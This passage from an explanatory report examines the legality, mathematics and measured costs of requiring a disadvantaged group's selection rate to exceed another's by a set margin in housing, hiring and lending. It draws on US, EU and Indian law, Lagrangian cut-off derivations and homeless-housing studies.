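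A temporary rule can have permanent effects if it changes what people do. Liu and colleagues describe a model by Lily Hu and Yiling Chen in which equal hiring rates in a temporary labour market eventually produce a fair permanent one. This result is more hopeful than Coate and Loury's, and an agency can't know in advance which model fits its case. It could set a review every three years and reduce the margin in stages, checking whether D's success rate or level of training falls after each reduction. The margin should lapse at a review unless the agency publishes new evidence that D still needs it.

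## What the law allows

An agency can give D a five-point lead in two ways, which most legal systems treat very differently. The explicit way is to look at each applicant's group. In the housing example where estimates of benefit run up to 1 in C and 0.8 in D, the agency meets the margin by accepting people in C with estimates above 0.72 and people in D with estimates above 0.536. It would select the same people by adding 0.184 to every estimate in D and using a cut-off of 0.72 for everyone.

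The neutral way to produce the margin is to use a criterion that a larger share of D meets. In the version of the example that tracks who has a home two years later, 150 of C's 600 applicants and 300 of D's 400 are high-risk. Suppose the agency runs a lottery in which 35.5% of high-risk applicants and 25.5% of the others get a place. Then 28% of C and 33% of D get one, and the agency does not have to ask which group an applicant belongs to.

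The table shows the law as of late 2026. D is a racial group in the US rows, women in the EU row and a disadvantaged caste group in the Indian row.

| Decision-maker | Explicit five-point margin | Neutral criterion with the same effect |
|---|---|---|
| US public agency | Almost certainly unlawful, except perhaps to remedy proven discrimination | Lawful if the purpose is to meet need, unsettled if the purpose is racial |
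| US employer | Unlawful if it changes test scores or cut-offs | Same as above |
| US for-profit lender | Unlawful, though two lawsuits challenge the newest rule | Lawful unless the criterion is an intentional proxy for race |
| EU employer | Unlawful if automatic | Lawful if the employer can justify the criterion |
| Indian public body | Untested, but reserved shares are lawful within limits | Generally lawful |

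### Race and the US Constitution

The Constitution guarantees everyone the equal protection of the laws. A public agency that classifies people by race must therefore pass "strict scrutiny". It must show that it has a compelling reason and that no less drastic measure would work. Private bodies that take federal money face the same test under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964.

The closest precedent for an explicit margin is *Gratz v. Bollinger* (2003). The University of Michigan scored applicants out of 150, guaranteed admission at 100 points, and automatically gave 20 points to every applicant from an underrepresented minority. The Supreme Court struck this down because the university awarded the bonus without assessing applicants individually, and because the bonus made race decisive for almost every minimally qualified minority applicant. The housing agency's bonus of 0.184 works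 the same way and is about a quarter of the cut-off, compared with a fifth at Michigan.

On the same day, in *Grutter v. Bollinger*, the Court upheld the admissions policy of Michigan's law school, where staff read each file as a whole and could count race as one factor among many. That approach could not guarantee a margin, because when readers judge each file on its own, nobody knows in advance what the selection rates will be. If the readers keep adjusting their judgements until D is five points ahead, they are applying a numerical rule.

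*Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) ended even the individual approach for most universities. The Court found the universities' goals, such as training future leaders, too vague for courts to measure. It also held that the policies relied on racial stereotypes, had no logical end point, and, because places are limited, disadvantaged the applicants they did not favor. Applicants may still write about how race has affected their lives, but any credit must be for a personal quality such as courage or determination, not for race.

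A margin with a published formula and a closing date would meet the first and last objections better than Harvard's policy did, but it does worse on the second. Compared with having no rule, the five-point margin takes 50 places from people in C because of their race. Reducing the margin to zero doesn't solve this, because equal selection rates also require two cut-offs in this example (0.70 and 0.56). The constitutional objection is to using race in individual decisions, so it applies to parity too.

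The Court still allows remedies for specific, identified discrimination that broke the law. In *United States v. Paradise* (1987), it upheld an order requiring Alabama's state police, which had shut out Black officers for decades, to give half of certain promotions to qualified Black candidates for a limited time. General discrimination in society isn't enough to justify such a remedy. In *City of Richmond v. J.A. Croson Co.* (1989), the Court struck down a rule that reserved 30% of the value of city building contracts for minority-owned firms, because the city hadn't shown that discrimination in its own construction industry justified the figure. If the agency that wrongly denied D 120 places can prove that number, it therefore has a much better legal case than an agency that wants to narrow a national wealth gap.

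Preferences by sex face a lower legal standard than preferences by race, and preferences for poor or homeless people need only a rational basis. The Americans with Disabilities Act does not let people without disabilities claim discrimination because someone preferred a disabled applicant. A five-point margin could therefore be lawful for disabled applicants and unlawful for Black applicants at the same agency, even if the evidence of disadvantage were identical.

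### Employment tests

Since 1991, US law has barred employers from adjusting scores, or using different cut-offs, on "employment related tests" because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Bent (2020), in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?*, cites a 2001 appeals court decision that adding a margin of ten points to every Black firefighter's score would break this rule.

The ban applies even when different treatment would make the test more accurate. Bent imagines a city whose written exam predicts success as a fire captain only for white candidates, and whose field test predicts it only for the others. The city may not weight the two parts differently by race. An employer therefore can't correct D's scores directly and would have to find a better test and give it to everyone. Courts have allowed different fitness standards for men and women, such as 30 push-ups for men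 and 14 for women, reasoning that the two standards are equally demanding. That reasoning would be hard to use in defence of a lead, which requires one group to do better than the other.

Courts have not settled whether the ban covers software that ranks applicants without a formal test. Bent expected them to struggle with systems that use race to counteract a bias the system would otherwise have. In 1979 and 1987 the Supreme Court allowed employers to adopt temporary, voluntary plans to open up jobs from which Black workers and women had been largely absent. But the Court stressed that the plans were meant to attain a balanced workforce, not to maintain one, so these rulings give little support to an ongoing requirement that a disadvantaged group do better. Today's Court also seems unlikely to read them generously. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), it held unanimously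 that members of majority groups need no extra evidence to bring a discrimination claim.

### Credit and special purpose programmes

Until 2026, lending was the main exception. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in credit, but in 1976 Congress let companies run special purpose credit programmes "to meet special social needs". A bank could limit a programme to Black applicants, for example, if it had a written plan and could show that they probably wouldn't get such credit on its usual terms. So and D'Ignazio found these programmes the most effective at closing the racial gap in housing wealth. A bank could have produced a margin by using one to approve enough extra applicants from D, although the exemption was for meeting unmet need, not simply for giving D a lead.

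In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the federal rules on credit discrimination, largely closed this route. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) bars for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for a programme. They may still use religion, marital status, age or income from public assistance, but only with evidence that each participant would otherwise be refused credit because of that characteristic. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, by the consumer advocacy group NCLC, gives the effective date as 21 July 2026 and concludes that the rule practically ends for-profit programmes.

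The CFPB reasoned that a programme limited by race discriminates against everyone outside it, so a lender needs one only if people would otherwise be refused credit because of their race. It found no such need because the Act already forbids those refusals. Consumer groups replied that a lender could meet the new evidence requirement only by admitting that it would otherwise break the law. The CFPB's reasoning also leaves out the repair argument, because the CFPB doesn't count a refusal based on low inherited wealth as one made "because of race".

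Other agencies followed. In June, Lee (2026) reported in *CFPB rescinds 2020 advisory opinion affecting SPCP offerings* that the CFPB had withdrawn its earlier advice on the programmes. In August, Volkova (2026) reported in *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance* that seven agencies had rescinded guidance encouraging lenders to offer the programmes.

The new rule may not last. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing group sued over it on 29 October, according to Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* counts this as the second such case. A partial win for the plaintiffs might change little, because the CFPB drafted the rule so that if a court strikes down only the ban on using race and sex, the evidence requirement will apply to their use instead.

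The new ban does not cover non-profit lenders or programmes that a statute expressly authorises for economically disadvantaged people, but other laws still apply to them. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked a grant contest open only to businesses owned by Black women, under an 1866 civil rights law that forbids racial discrimination in contracts. How that law applies to special purpose lending is unsettled.

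A lender can't build the margin into its ordinary credit model either, because age is the only protected characteristic that a scoring system may use under the CFPB's rule. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, show that such bans can hurt or help a disadvantaged group. They audited about 80,000 personal loans from an online platform and found that risk estimates made without race or gender were too high for women and too low for Black borrowers. Adding race and gender would have corrected both errors, which would have helped women and hurt Black borrowers.

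### Neutral criteria and the reason for choosing them

Neutral criteria can lawfully give one group a very large lead over another. Massachusetts once gave military veterans absolute priority for many public jobs, when more than 98% of the state's veterans were men. The Supreme Court upheld this in *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979) because the state hadn't adopted the preference in order to disadvantage women, even though that effect was foreseeable. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), a housing case, the Court said that housing authorities may use race-neutral tools to combat racial isolation, and that being aware of race while doing so isn't unlawful in itself.

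The housing agency's lottery is therefore safe if the agency gives high-risk applicants better odds because they need housing more. It is less safe if the agency first decides that D should lead by five points and then adjusts the odds until it does, which is how the figures of 35.5% and 25.5% were calculated. The CFPB makes the same distinction for lenders. A lender may run programmes for poor neighbourhoods or people on low incomes even if they mostly help one race, but it may not design a criterion as a proxy to favour that race. A written margin is awkward evidence because it records the racial aim that the neutral criterion is supposed not to have.

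The Supreme Court agreed in October 2026 to hear a case that could clarify part of this. *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (Balingit, 2026) describes a dispute over four selective schools in Montgomery County, Maryland. After the district began considering poverty at applicants' previous schools, the share of Asian American pupils fell. Pupils now enter a lottery if they score well enough on a standardised test, but those from richer schools, where Asian American pupils are concentrated, need a higher score. A group of parents says the district designed the policy to admit more Black and Latino pupils. Lower courts dismissed the claim because Asian American pupils still did better than their share of the applicants would predict.

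That comparison protects policies that aim for equal selection rates, but not policies that give D a lead. C makes up 60% of the housing applicants. It gets 60% of the places under equal selection rates, but 56% under the five-point margin. Any lead for D puts C below its share of the applicants. Challengers to a neutral policy that produced a lead could therefore show the harm that the Maryland parents couldn't, although they would still have to prove intent. If the Supreme Court decides that challengers don't need to show disproportionate harm, policies that aim only for equal rates will be open to challenge too. Law360's *Supreme Court To Tackle Admissions Bias Circuit Split* notes that the Court had turned away two similar cases since 2023.

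A neutral practice can also be unlawful without any intent to discriminate. This is the doctrine of disparate impact, which applies if the practice falls much more heavily on a protected group and the decision-maker can't justify it. Under a rule of thumb that US agencies adopted for hiring in 1978, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate is a warning sign. With no fairness rule, D's rate is 56% of C's. With a five-point margin, C's rate is 85% of D's, which passes. But when the agency has only 200 places, the same margin gives rates of 18% for C and 23% for D, so C's rate is 78% of D's, just below four-fifths.

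Disparate impact has given employers and lenders a reason to reduce D's shortfall, but it has never entitled D to a lead. That reason has weakened. An executive order of April 2025 directed federal agencies to stop using the doctrine as far as possible, and the CFPB has now declared that it doesn't apply under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. As a result, people in C can also no longer rely on that Act's rules to challenge a neutral lending programme just because D gains more from it. The doctrine still applies in housing, where the Supreme Court recognised it in 2015, and in employment, where Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991.

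### Positive action in the European Union

EU law allows "positive action" for disadvantaged groups, and the Court of Justice has set its limits mainly in cases about women's jobs. In *Kalanke* (1995), an equally qualified man and woman applied for a management post in Bremen's parks department. A local law gave the woman automatic preference because women held fewer than half of the posts at that level. The Court ruled that EU law did not allow this "absolute and unconditional priority".

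Two years later, in *Marschall*, the Court accepted a similar rule for teachers in North Rhine-Westphalia. That rule also preferred women over equally qualified men, but it made an exception if reasons specific to an individual man tilted the balance in his favour. The Court said that employers tend to promote men over equally qualified women because of stereotypes, so equal qualifications don't guarantee equal chances. A preference is lawful if every man gets an objective assessment that could overturn it. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), the Court rejected a Swedish rule that preferred a less qualified woman for a professorship unless the difference in qualifications was very large.

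If the housing example's estimates were scores for a job, a five-point margin would fail under these rulings because it would automatically prefer someone in D with a score of 0.54 to someone in C with a score of 0.71. A lawful tie-break would not produce that margin. If the employer treated all scores between 0.6 and 0.7 as equal and preferred D throughout that band, D would get 100 of the 300 places and still be 8.3 points behind. Exceptions for individual men would widen the gap. A tie-break can put D ahead only if the groups' scores are much closer than in this example.

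A margin is more likely to be lawful if it applies before the final hiring decision. In *Badeck* (2000), the Court accepted rules from the German state of Hesse that reserved at least half of certain training places for women and guaranteed interviews to qualified women. These rules helped women compete for jobs without deciding who got them. A 2022 directive keeps this distinction. It set large listed companies a target of 40% of non-executive directors from the underrepresented sex by 30 June 2026, but it allows preference only between equally qualified candidates and leaves room for exceptions.

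For housing, the EU's Race Equality Directive lets member states adopt measures to compensate for disadvantages linked to ethnic origin. It is unsettled how strictly the Court would apply its employment rulings to these measures. The neutral route is safer than in the United States in one respect, because courts usually ask whether a criterion that disadvantages a group is a proportionate way to pursue a legitimate aim. Giving housing to people at high risk of homelessness should easily meet that test.

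### Reserved shares in India

India's Constitution allows the state to reserve a fixed share of university places and public jobs for disadvantaged castes and tribes. US and EU law mostly forbid such quotas. The central government reserves 15% for Scheduled Castes, 7.5% for Scheduled Tribes, 27% for Other Backward Classes and, since 2019, 10% for poorer people outside those groups.

A reserved share is a quota, and the lead it gives D depends partly on how places are counted. In India, a member of a reserved group who wins an open place on merit normally doesn't use up a reserved one. The table applies this method to the housing agency's 300 places.

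| Share reserved for D | r_C | r_D | r_D − r_C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4% | 20.5% | −15.9 points |
| 27% | 29% | 31.5% | +2.5 points |
| 31% | 28% | 33% | +5 points |
| 50% | 22.7% | 40.9% | +18.2 points |

The 27% puts D's members slightly ahead because they also compete for the open places. If it were only a minimum for D's total, it would change nothing, since D already gets 82 places without it.

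India's courts limit the share of positions that can be reserved for disadvantaged groups, but not the margin by which those groups may do better. In *Indra Sawhney* (1992), the Supreme Court upheld the 27% reservation but held that reservations should not exceed 50% except in extraordinary circumstances. It applied that ceiling in 2021 to strike down a reservation for the Maratha community in Maharashtra. In 2022 it ruled by three to two that the 10% reservation for poorer people could take the total above 50%, with the majority reasoning that the ceiling isn't rigid and concerns reservations for backward classes.

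In the housing example, a five-point margin stays well below the ceiling. But if D made up 800 of the 1,000 applicants, with the same spread of estimates, the agency would have to reserve about 63% of the places to put D five points ahead. A margin is more likely to exceed the ceiling when the disadvantaged group is larger.

India's Supreme Court has also addressed the complaint that preferences help the wrong members of a group. In *Indra Sawhney*, it excluded the better-off "creamy layer" of the Other Backward Classes from reservations. In *State of Punjab v. Davinder Singh* (2024), six of seven judges allowed states to divide the Scheduled Castes and reserve places for the worst-off castes among them, if the states have evidence that those castes are worse off. A margin for D as a whole doesn't exclude better-off members or reserve places for the worst-off unless the agency adds a rule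 that does so.

No leading Indian case concerns a rule that one group's selection rate must exceed another's by a set margin. The constitutional clause on public jobs allows reservations for backward classes that are "not adequately represented", so it supports helping a group catch up more clearly than requiring it to stay ahead. Measures based on income are lawful, but the existing 10% reservation for poorer people would work against disadvantaged group D because it excludes anyone whose caste or tribe already has a reservation.

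## Building the margin into a decision rule

Once an agency has chosen a lawful margin, it needs a procedure for selecting applicants. In the housing example, estimates of benefit run up to 1 for C's 600 applicants and up to 0.8 for D's 400. The agency wants the highest total benefit from its 300 places while keeping D's selection rate at least m higher than C's. The best procedure uses a separate cut-off for each group, and calculating the cut-offs also shows how much each extra point of margin reduces total benefit.

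### Deriving the two cut-offs

The method of Lagrange multipliers gives each condition a price. Let μ be the price of a place and λ the price of D's lead. Instead of maximising total benefit under two separate conditions, the agency maximises a single expression, the Lagrangian:

total benefit + μ × (300 − places used) + λ × (r_D − r_C − m)

Selecting one more person from D uses a place and raises r_D by 1/400. Selecting one more from C uses a place and raises r_C by 1/600. If the person's estimated benefit is b, the expression therefore changes by b − μ + λ/400 for someone in D and by b − μ − λ/600 for someone in C. The agency should select everyone for whom the change is positive, which gives the two cut-offs:

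t_D = μ − λ/400 and t_C = μ + λ/600

With a five-point margin and every place filled, the selection rates are 28% for C and 33% for D. Taking the top 28% of C requires a cut-off of 0.72, and taking the top 33% of D requires 0.67 × 0.8 = 0.536. The difference between the cut-offs, 0.184, equals λ × (1/400 + 1/600), or λ/240, so λ is about 44 and μ is about 0.646.

No other policy that meets both conditions can have a higher total benefit than the cut-off policy. For any policy that meets them, the two added terms in the Lagrangian are zero or more, so its total benefit is no higher than its Lagrangian. The cut-off policy has the highest Lagrangian, and its total benefit equals that Lagrangian because filling all 300 places and producing exactly a five-point lead makes both added terms zero. Meeting the margin by leaving places empty therefore cannot do better either.

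The two multipliers measure how much the total changes when the number of places or the margin changes. One more place would add about 0.646. Raising the margin by one percentage point moves 2.4 places from C to D. Each move replaces a person whose estimate is 0.72 with one whose estimate is 0.536, so the total falls by 2.4 × 0.184, or about 0.44. The multiplier for the margin is 44 because it is expressed per 100 percentage points.

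*Optimal Policy Learning under Budget and Coverage Constraints* (2026) derives similar multipliers for a programme that has a budget and must treat a minimum number of people. The multiplier on the minimum is zero if the programme would treat that many people anyway. Likewise, if D would already lead by 15 points, as when the two ranges of estimates are swapped, λ is zero and everybody faces the same cut-off. The paper's rule also allows for people who cost different amounts to treat. The housing agency could do this by multiplying μ by the cost of each person's place, so that a more expensive place has to produce more benefit.

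### What each point of margin costs

| Required lead for D | Cut-off for C | Cut-off for D | Multiplier | Total benefit | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (D is 15.9 points behind) | 0.636 | 0.636 | 0 | 237.3 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 34 | 234.6 | 1.1% |
| 5 points | 0.72 | 0.536 | 44 | 232.7 | 1.9% |
| 10 points | 0.74 | 0.512 | 55 | 230.2 | 3.0% |
| 20 points | 0.78 | 0.464 | 76 | 223.7 | 5.7% |
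| 75 points | 1.00 | 0.20 | 192 | 150.0 | 36.8% |

The loss grows with the square of the distance from the unconstrained result. The agency first moves places from people in C just above the common cut-off to people in D just below it, which loses almost no benefit. Later moves involve people whose estimates are further apart. Moving D's rate relative to C's by one point from the unconstrained result reduces benefit by about 0.01 units, while the 21-point move needed for a five-point lead reduces it by 4.6.

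These losses are only as reliable as the estimates. Suppose that D's estimates are 20% too low, so that people in D gain as much from a place as people in C. The true total is then about 252 with no rule and 255 with the five-point margin. The margin would increase the total by 2.7 units rather than reduce it by 4.6, as estimated.

### Margin, bonus and weight

A bonus of 0.184 for everyone in D selects the same people. So does multiplying every estimate in D by a priority weight of 1.34 (0.72 divided by 0.536), with a cut-off of 0.72 for everyone. With these applicants, nobody could tell from the results which rule the agency had used.

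The three rules produce different results once the applicants or the number of places change. In the table, the bonus and weight stay fixed, and the agency adjusts the common cut-off to fill its places.

| Change | Lead with margin | Lead with bonus | Lead with weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 200 places | 5 | 2.7 | 5.7 |
| 600 places | 5 | 11.8 | 2.9 |
| 400 applicants in C, 600 in D | 5 | 4.8 | 5.1 |
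| D's estimates run up to 0.6 | 5 | −12.6 | −15.4 |
| D's estimates run up to 1 | 5 | 18.4 | 19.9 |
| D's run up to 1, C's to 0.8 | 15.2 | 35.2 | 33.8 |

The results change little with the size of the groups but a great deal with the estimates. If D's estimates fall, the bonus and weight leave D well behind, while the margin keeps it ahead but is harder to meet (the multiplier rises from 44 to 76). If D's estimates catch up with C's, the bonus and weight give D unintended leads of nearly 20 points.

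Changing the number of places affects the bonus and the weight in opposite ways. With 600 places, the common cut-off is lower, and D would trail by less even without help. The bonus still adds 0.184 to everyone in D, so D's lead grows. The weight adds less to low estimates than to high ones, so its effect near the cut-off shrinks.

With a margin, the agency therefore fixes the lead and gives up as much benefit as that requires. With a bonus, it fixes how much benefit it will give up to select someone from D instead of C, and the lead varies. The better choice depends on how bad it would be to miss the intended lead. Çelebi's *Adaptive Priority Mechanisms* shows that fixed bonuses are optimal only for an authority that is risk-neutral about diversity, meaning that it would accept a bad year in exchange for an equally good one. Quotas are optimal only for an authority extremely averse to that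 risk. A margin resembles a quota here because it protects the lead however much benefit the agency gives up.

Most agencies are probably somewhere in between. The paper's alternative is to make the adjustment depend on how many people from the group the authority selects. Suppose the housing agency's bonus is 0.184 when D leads by five points, and falls by 0.02 for each point above that or rises by 0.02 for each point below. With 200 places D leads by 4.3 points, and with 600 places by 7.1. If D's estimates run up to 1, the lead is 9.5 points, compared with 18.4 under a fixed bonus. If they run only up to 0.6, the two groups' selection rates are almost equal. This rule is harder to explain to applicants than a fixed bonus, but it avoids the most extreme results of both simpler rules.

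### When no policy meets the margin

A margin is sometimes impossible to meet, whereas an agency can always apply a bonus or a weight. With 300 places, D's lead can't exceed 75 points even if every place goes to D. A five-point margin needs at least 20 places, since 5% of D is 20 people. If the agency has to fill every place, that margin is also impossible above 970 places, because more than 95% of C must get a place even after everyone in D has one.

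Other promises narrow the range further. If the agency also guarantees C a selection rate of at least 25%, C needs 150 of the 300 places, and D's lead can't be more than 12.5 points. If the required margin is larger than that, software that searches for the right multiplier will keep raising it, because no multiplier can produce a lead that the places don't allow. The specification should state which promise the agency will relax if it can't keep them all.

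### Margins in outcomes, and measures that reverse the ranking

Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, consider every rule for making yes-or-no decisions from data, including rules that use group membership. They prove that the rules offering the best trade-offs between the decision-maker's goal and fairness all apply a cut-off to each person's probability of success, with a separate cut-off for each group. Their theorem covers any measure of fairness calculated from the groups' average benefits, so it applies to a required lead in selection rates, while earlier theorems covered only rules that demand full equality. It still applies when places are limited, because the selection rates alone determine how many places the agency uses.

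The theorem doesn't depend on how engineers build the system. Wilms and Heitz give an example of a trained algorithm that had no access to group membership but still ended up with separate cut-offs, because other information about people can reveal their group. Deleting the group field from an agency's records therefore doesn't guarantee that both groups face the same standard.

To find the best trade-offs, an agency needs to know only how the probabilities are distributed within each group, which is easier to estimate than each person's probability. It can then test many pairs of cut-offs and discard any pair that does worse than another on both goals. Wilms and Heitz did this for an invented population, with 1,000 possible cut-offs per group. They also tested rules that select people *below* a cut-off, which brought the total to four million combinations.

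That reversed kind of rule is sometimes best. If fairness concerns selection rates, the agency always takes the people at the top of each list. But other measures of fairness can conflict with the decision-maker's goal. For example, a training scheme with a fixed number of places may aim to get as many trainees as possible into jobs, while a rule requires D to lead by a set margin in how much the training improves people's chances. If the chances of those least likely to find a job improve most, a large enough margin will make the scheme start from the bottom of D's list.

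This doesn't happen if the goal and the margin measure the same benefit. Suppose the housing agency's estimates are chances of being housed in two years, and nobody without a place will be housed. For a margin in outcome rates, λ multiplies each person's benefit, so the rule applies a priority weight instead of a bonus. A five-point lead in outcomes requires cut-offs of 0.767 for C and 0.480 for D, which is equivalent to giving D's benefits 1.60 times the weight of C's. D gets 160 places and C gets 140, and the expected number of people housed falls by 4.7%, to 226. A five-point margin in outcomes reduces the total by more than twice as much as a five-point margin in selection rates.

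### Training a model to meet the margin

So far the agency has only had to choose cut-offs for finished estimates. It could instead train a model that makes the decisions directly and build the margin into the training. Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, call such conditions rate constraints, because they limit how often a model makes a positive decision about particular sets of people. One of their examples keeps a model's rate for men within ten per cent of its rate for women. Their general form also allows a required lead, written as m − (r_D − r_C) ≤ 0.

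Instead of a constraint, engineers often add a penalty to the training objective that grows as the model gets further from the target. Cotter and colleagues found constraints easier to work with. A requirement that a model find 80% of the relevant cases in India means the same thing however many other requirements there are. Penalties interact, and someone has to choose a weight for each. For the same reason, a five-point margin is easier to state and check than a penalty weight.

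Rate constraints are hard to train with because the usual methods improve a model through many small adjustments, each guided by how the result would change. A selection rate changes only when someone's decision switches between no and yes, so a tiny adjustment usually has no effect on it. Engineers can replace the rate with a smooth approximation, but the finished model may then miss or overshoot the real target. Cotter and colleagues use the approximation only to adjust the model, and use the real rates to adjust the multipliers.

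The second problem is that the right multiplier may not exist. Suppose the agency has only two models, one that leaves D 15.9 points behind with a total benefit of 237.3, and one that puts D 10 points ahead with a total of 230.2. The first model is better until the multiplier reaches about 27, after which the second is better. Software that raises the multiplier when D's lead is too small and lowers it when the lead is too large will switch back and forth between the two models forever.

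The solution with a mathematical guarantee is to choose between models at random. Using the second model 81% of the time gives D an expected lead of five points. Cotter and colleagues show that the mixture needs at most one more model than there are constraints, so a single margin needs at most two models. But if the agency draws one model for each round, D will be either far behind or ten points ahead. If it draws separately for each applicant, two identical people may get different answers, which would be hard to defend in housing. Cotter and colleagues also tested methods that produce a single model, which are more practical but have no guarantee.

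### The Los Angeles housing study

The zero-margin rule for housing homeless people in Los Angeles is the closest researchers have come to testing a margin on real records. Tang and colleagues used 63,764 assessments from 2015 to 2019. They designed their policies using data on people assessed through 2017 and tested them on people assessed in 2018 and 2019. There was enough rapid rehousing for 14.2% of people, and enough permanent supportive housing, in two forms, for another 8.7%. A good outcome meant no recorded return to a shelter, safe haven or street outreach programme within two years.

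Each kind of housing has its own queue and a penalty, which works like μ. When someone applies, the software estimates their chance of a good outcome with each kind of housing and with none, subtracts each kind's penalty from its estimate, and picks the option with the highest result. Suppose a person's chance is 50% without housing, 62% with rapid rehousing and 75% with permanent housing, and the penalties are 0.05 and 0.20. The results are 0.50, 0.57 and 0.55, so the person joins the queue for rapid rehousing. Each home goes to the first person in the queue for that kind of housing.

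The zero-margin rule can only lower prices for minority groups and raise them for white people, whereas a parity rule could move either group's prices in either direction. If the price of permanent housing fell to 0.17 for the person in the example, permanent housing would be the best option, at 0.58. The researchers scale the change to the size of the group, as with λ/400 and λ/600. A version for outcomes multiplies the estimated chances, like a priority weight, instead of changing the prices.

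| Policy | Good outcomes |
|---|---|
| No housing for anyone | 54.25% |
| Historical decisions | 59.46% |
| Cut-offs on the existing vulnerability score | 59.80% |
| New policy, no fairness rule | 62.53% |
| New policy, zero margin in housing | 62.51% |
| New policy, zero margin in outcomes | 62.53% |
| New policy with perfect foresight | 63.45% |

Tang and colleagues calculate that the new policy would help about 500 more people a year leave homelessness than the historical decisions did. Adding the zero-margin rule for housing lowers that number by roughly three. Historically, Hispanic people and those in the "Other" category were less likely than white people to get permanent housing. Without a fairness rule, the new policy kept those gaps and also made Black people slightly less likely than white people to get permanent housing. With the rule, every minority group was at least as likely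 as white people to get each kind of housing, even in the test data.

The outcome rule, by contrast, had nothing to correct, because every minority group already did at least as well as white people under the historical decisions. The new policy preserved this. This result is consistent with the city's finding that Black people returned to homelessness more often, since that finding concerned people who had received permanent supportive housing, while the study's outcome rate covers everyone assessed.

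All the percentages for new policies are estimates from statistical models, because the records show only what happened to each person with the housing they got, not what would have happened with another kind. The researchers assumed that the records include everything that influenced both the case managers' decisions and people's outcomes. They checked the models' accuracy by race and found it similar across groups, except for "Other", which was probably too small to judge. The definition of success is also generous, since someone who moved away and never used the city's services again would count as a good outcome. A difference of 0.02 points is far too small to measure reliably with these methods and data, although the evidence does suggest that the loss was small.

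It is weak evidence of how much larger margins would worsen overall results, because Tang and colleagues didn't test any positive margin. Their unconstrained policy was already fairly close to meeting the zero-margin rule, and in the housing example the first small move away from the unconstrained result also has almost no effect on overall results. A ten-point lead in Los Angeles could worsen them much more than a simple extrapolation from 0.02 would suggest.

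Waits would also be short. In simulations of the policy without a fairness rule, people waited an average of 18 days for rapid rehousing, compared with 213 historically, and 30 days for permanent housing, compared with 266 to 373. This is partly because the policy puts people in a queue only if they are likely to get a home. About three-quarters of applicants would learn straight away that they weren't getting one, which may be harder to accept than a place on a long waiting list.

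### The youth housing study

*Learning Resource Allocation Policies from Observational Data* used records of homeless young people from 16 US communities and set a floor instead of a margin. The floor is a minimum rate of stable exit from homelessness for each racial group, and the designers can raise it until no policy meets it. By the researchers' preferred estimates for comparing groups, the new policy had an exit rate of 75% without the floor and 76% with it. The decisions in the records had a rate of 73%, and the official scoring guidelines would have had a rate of 63%.

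A fairness rule can't normally improve the total, since the agency could have chosen the same policy without it. Here, though, the policy with the floor could divide the queues by race as well as by vulnerability score, while the policy without it used only the score. The policy with the floor therefore had more information for matching people to housing, so the comparison doesn't isolate the floor's effect on the total.

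When the policy could treat people differently by race, it gave permanent housing to the highest-scoring young people of every race and to Black young people with middling scores, much like a lower cut-off for one group. The worst-off racial group then had a 76% exit rate. When everyone with the same score had to be eligible for the same housing, that group's rate was 73%, still better than the 69% in the records. Much of the group's improvement therefore came from matching people to housing better, which an agency could do even where the law forbids it to use race.

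### Where priority costs more

In other programmes, giving one group priority can reduce the total number of people served by much more. In *The Price of Imposing Vertical Equity Through Asymmetric Outcome Constraints*, Breugem and Van Wassenhove (2022) studied a family-planning organisation whose teams travel to remote and poor areas of a large African country. Donors often require a minimum share of clients to come from a priority group such as young women. Breugem and Van Wassenhove classed the half of the sites with the highest proportions of young women as priority sites, then calculated how many clients the organisation would lose by meeting different minimums. Giving the priority sites all the visits would reduce the number of clients by between 10% and almost 50%.

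The loss depended mainly on how quickly repeat visits to a site stopped attracting new clients. In one version of the model, doubling the visits to a site brought in about 70% more clients, and in a second version only 20% more. The loss was much larger in the second version, because the organisation had to keep returning to the same sites while people elsewhere went unserved. This was true even in a rural region where priority sites attracted more clients per visit than the others (22 compared with 18). To estimate the loss from giving priority, an agency therefore needs to know both the average benefit in each group and how fast the benefit falls as it goes further down the priority group's list.

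Prioritizing a group sacrifices little overall benefit when that group gains the most. In the researchers' model of Covid-19 vaccination, people aged 85 and over were 2.7 times as likely to die as those aged 75 to 84, and 6.7 times as likely as those aged 65 to 74. If every dose is equally effective within an age group, giving all the doses to the oldest group prevents the most deaths, so prioritizing that group sacrifices no overall benefit. Sharing the doses equally among the three groups prevents only about half as many deaths.

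Breugem and Van Wassenhove also provide a formula for the largest possible loss, which needs only a few facts about each group. Its result can be far higher than the actual loss. In the housing example, the five-point margin gives D 38% of the total benefit. The formula puts the largest possible loss from guaranteeing this share at 36% of the total, or 21% after allowing for what D would receive anyway, but the actual loss is 1.9%. The researchers recommend using the formula in early discussions with donors, followed by an exact calculation if the possible loss looks high.

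Without such facts, no general guarantee is possible. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* defines the price of fairness as the share of the best achievable total that a fairness rule gives up, and proves that it can come arbitrarily close to 100% for a one-off decision. A margin can also cause losses this large. If the housing agency had only 20 places, a five-point margin would send all of them to D. This would reduce the total benefit by about 21% under the estimates used here, but by nearly 100% if people in D gained almost nothing from a place.

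## Checking that the margin is met

An auditor may be checking whether the housing agency met its five-point margin in the round that has just finished, or whether its rule will meet the margin among future applicants. In the finished round, the agency selected 132 of 400 applicants in D (33%) and 168 of 600 in C (28%), so D led by five points. If the records are right, the auditor doesn't need to estimate anything. The auditor can only estimate the lead among future applicants, because this year's 1,000 applicants are a sample, and another 1,000 could have produced a different lead.

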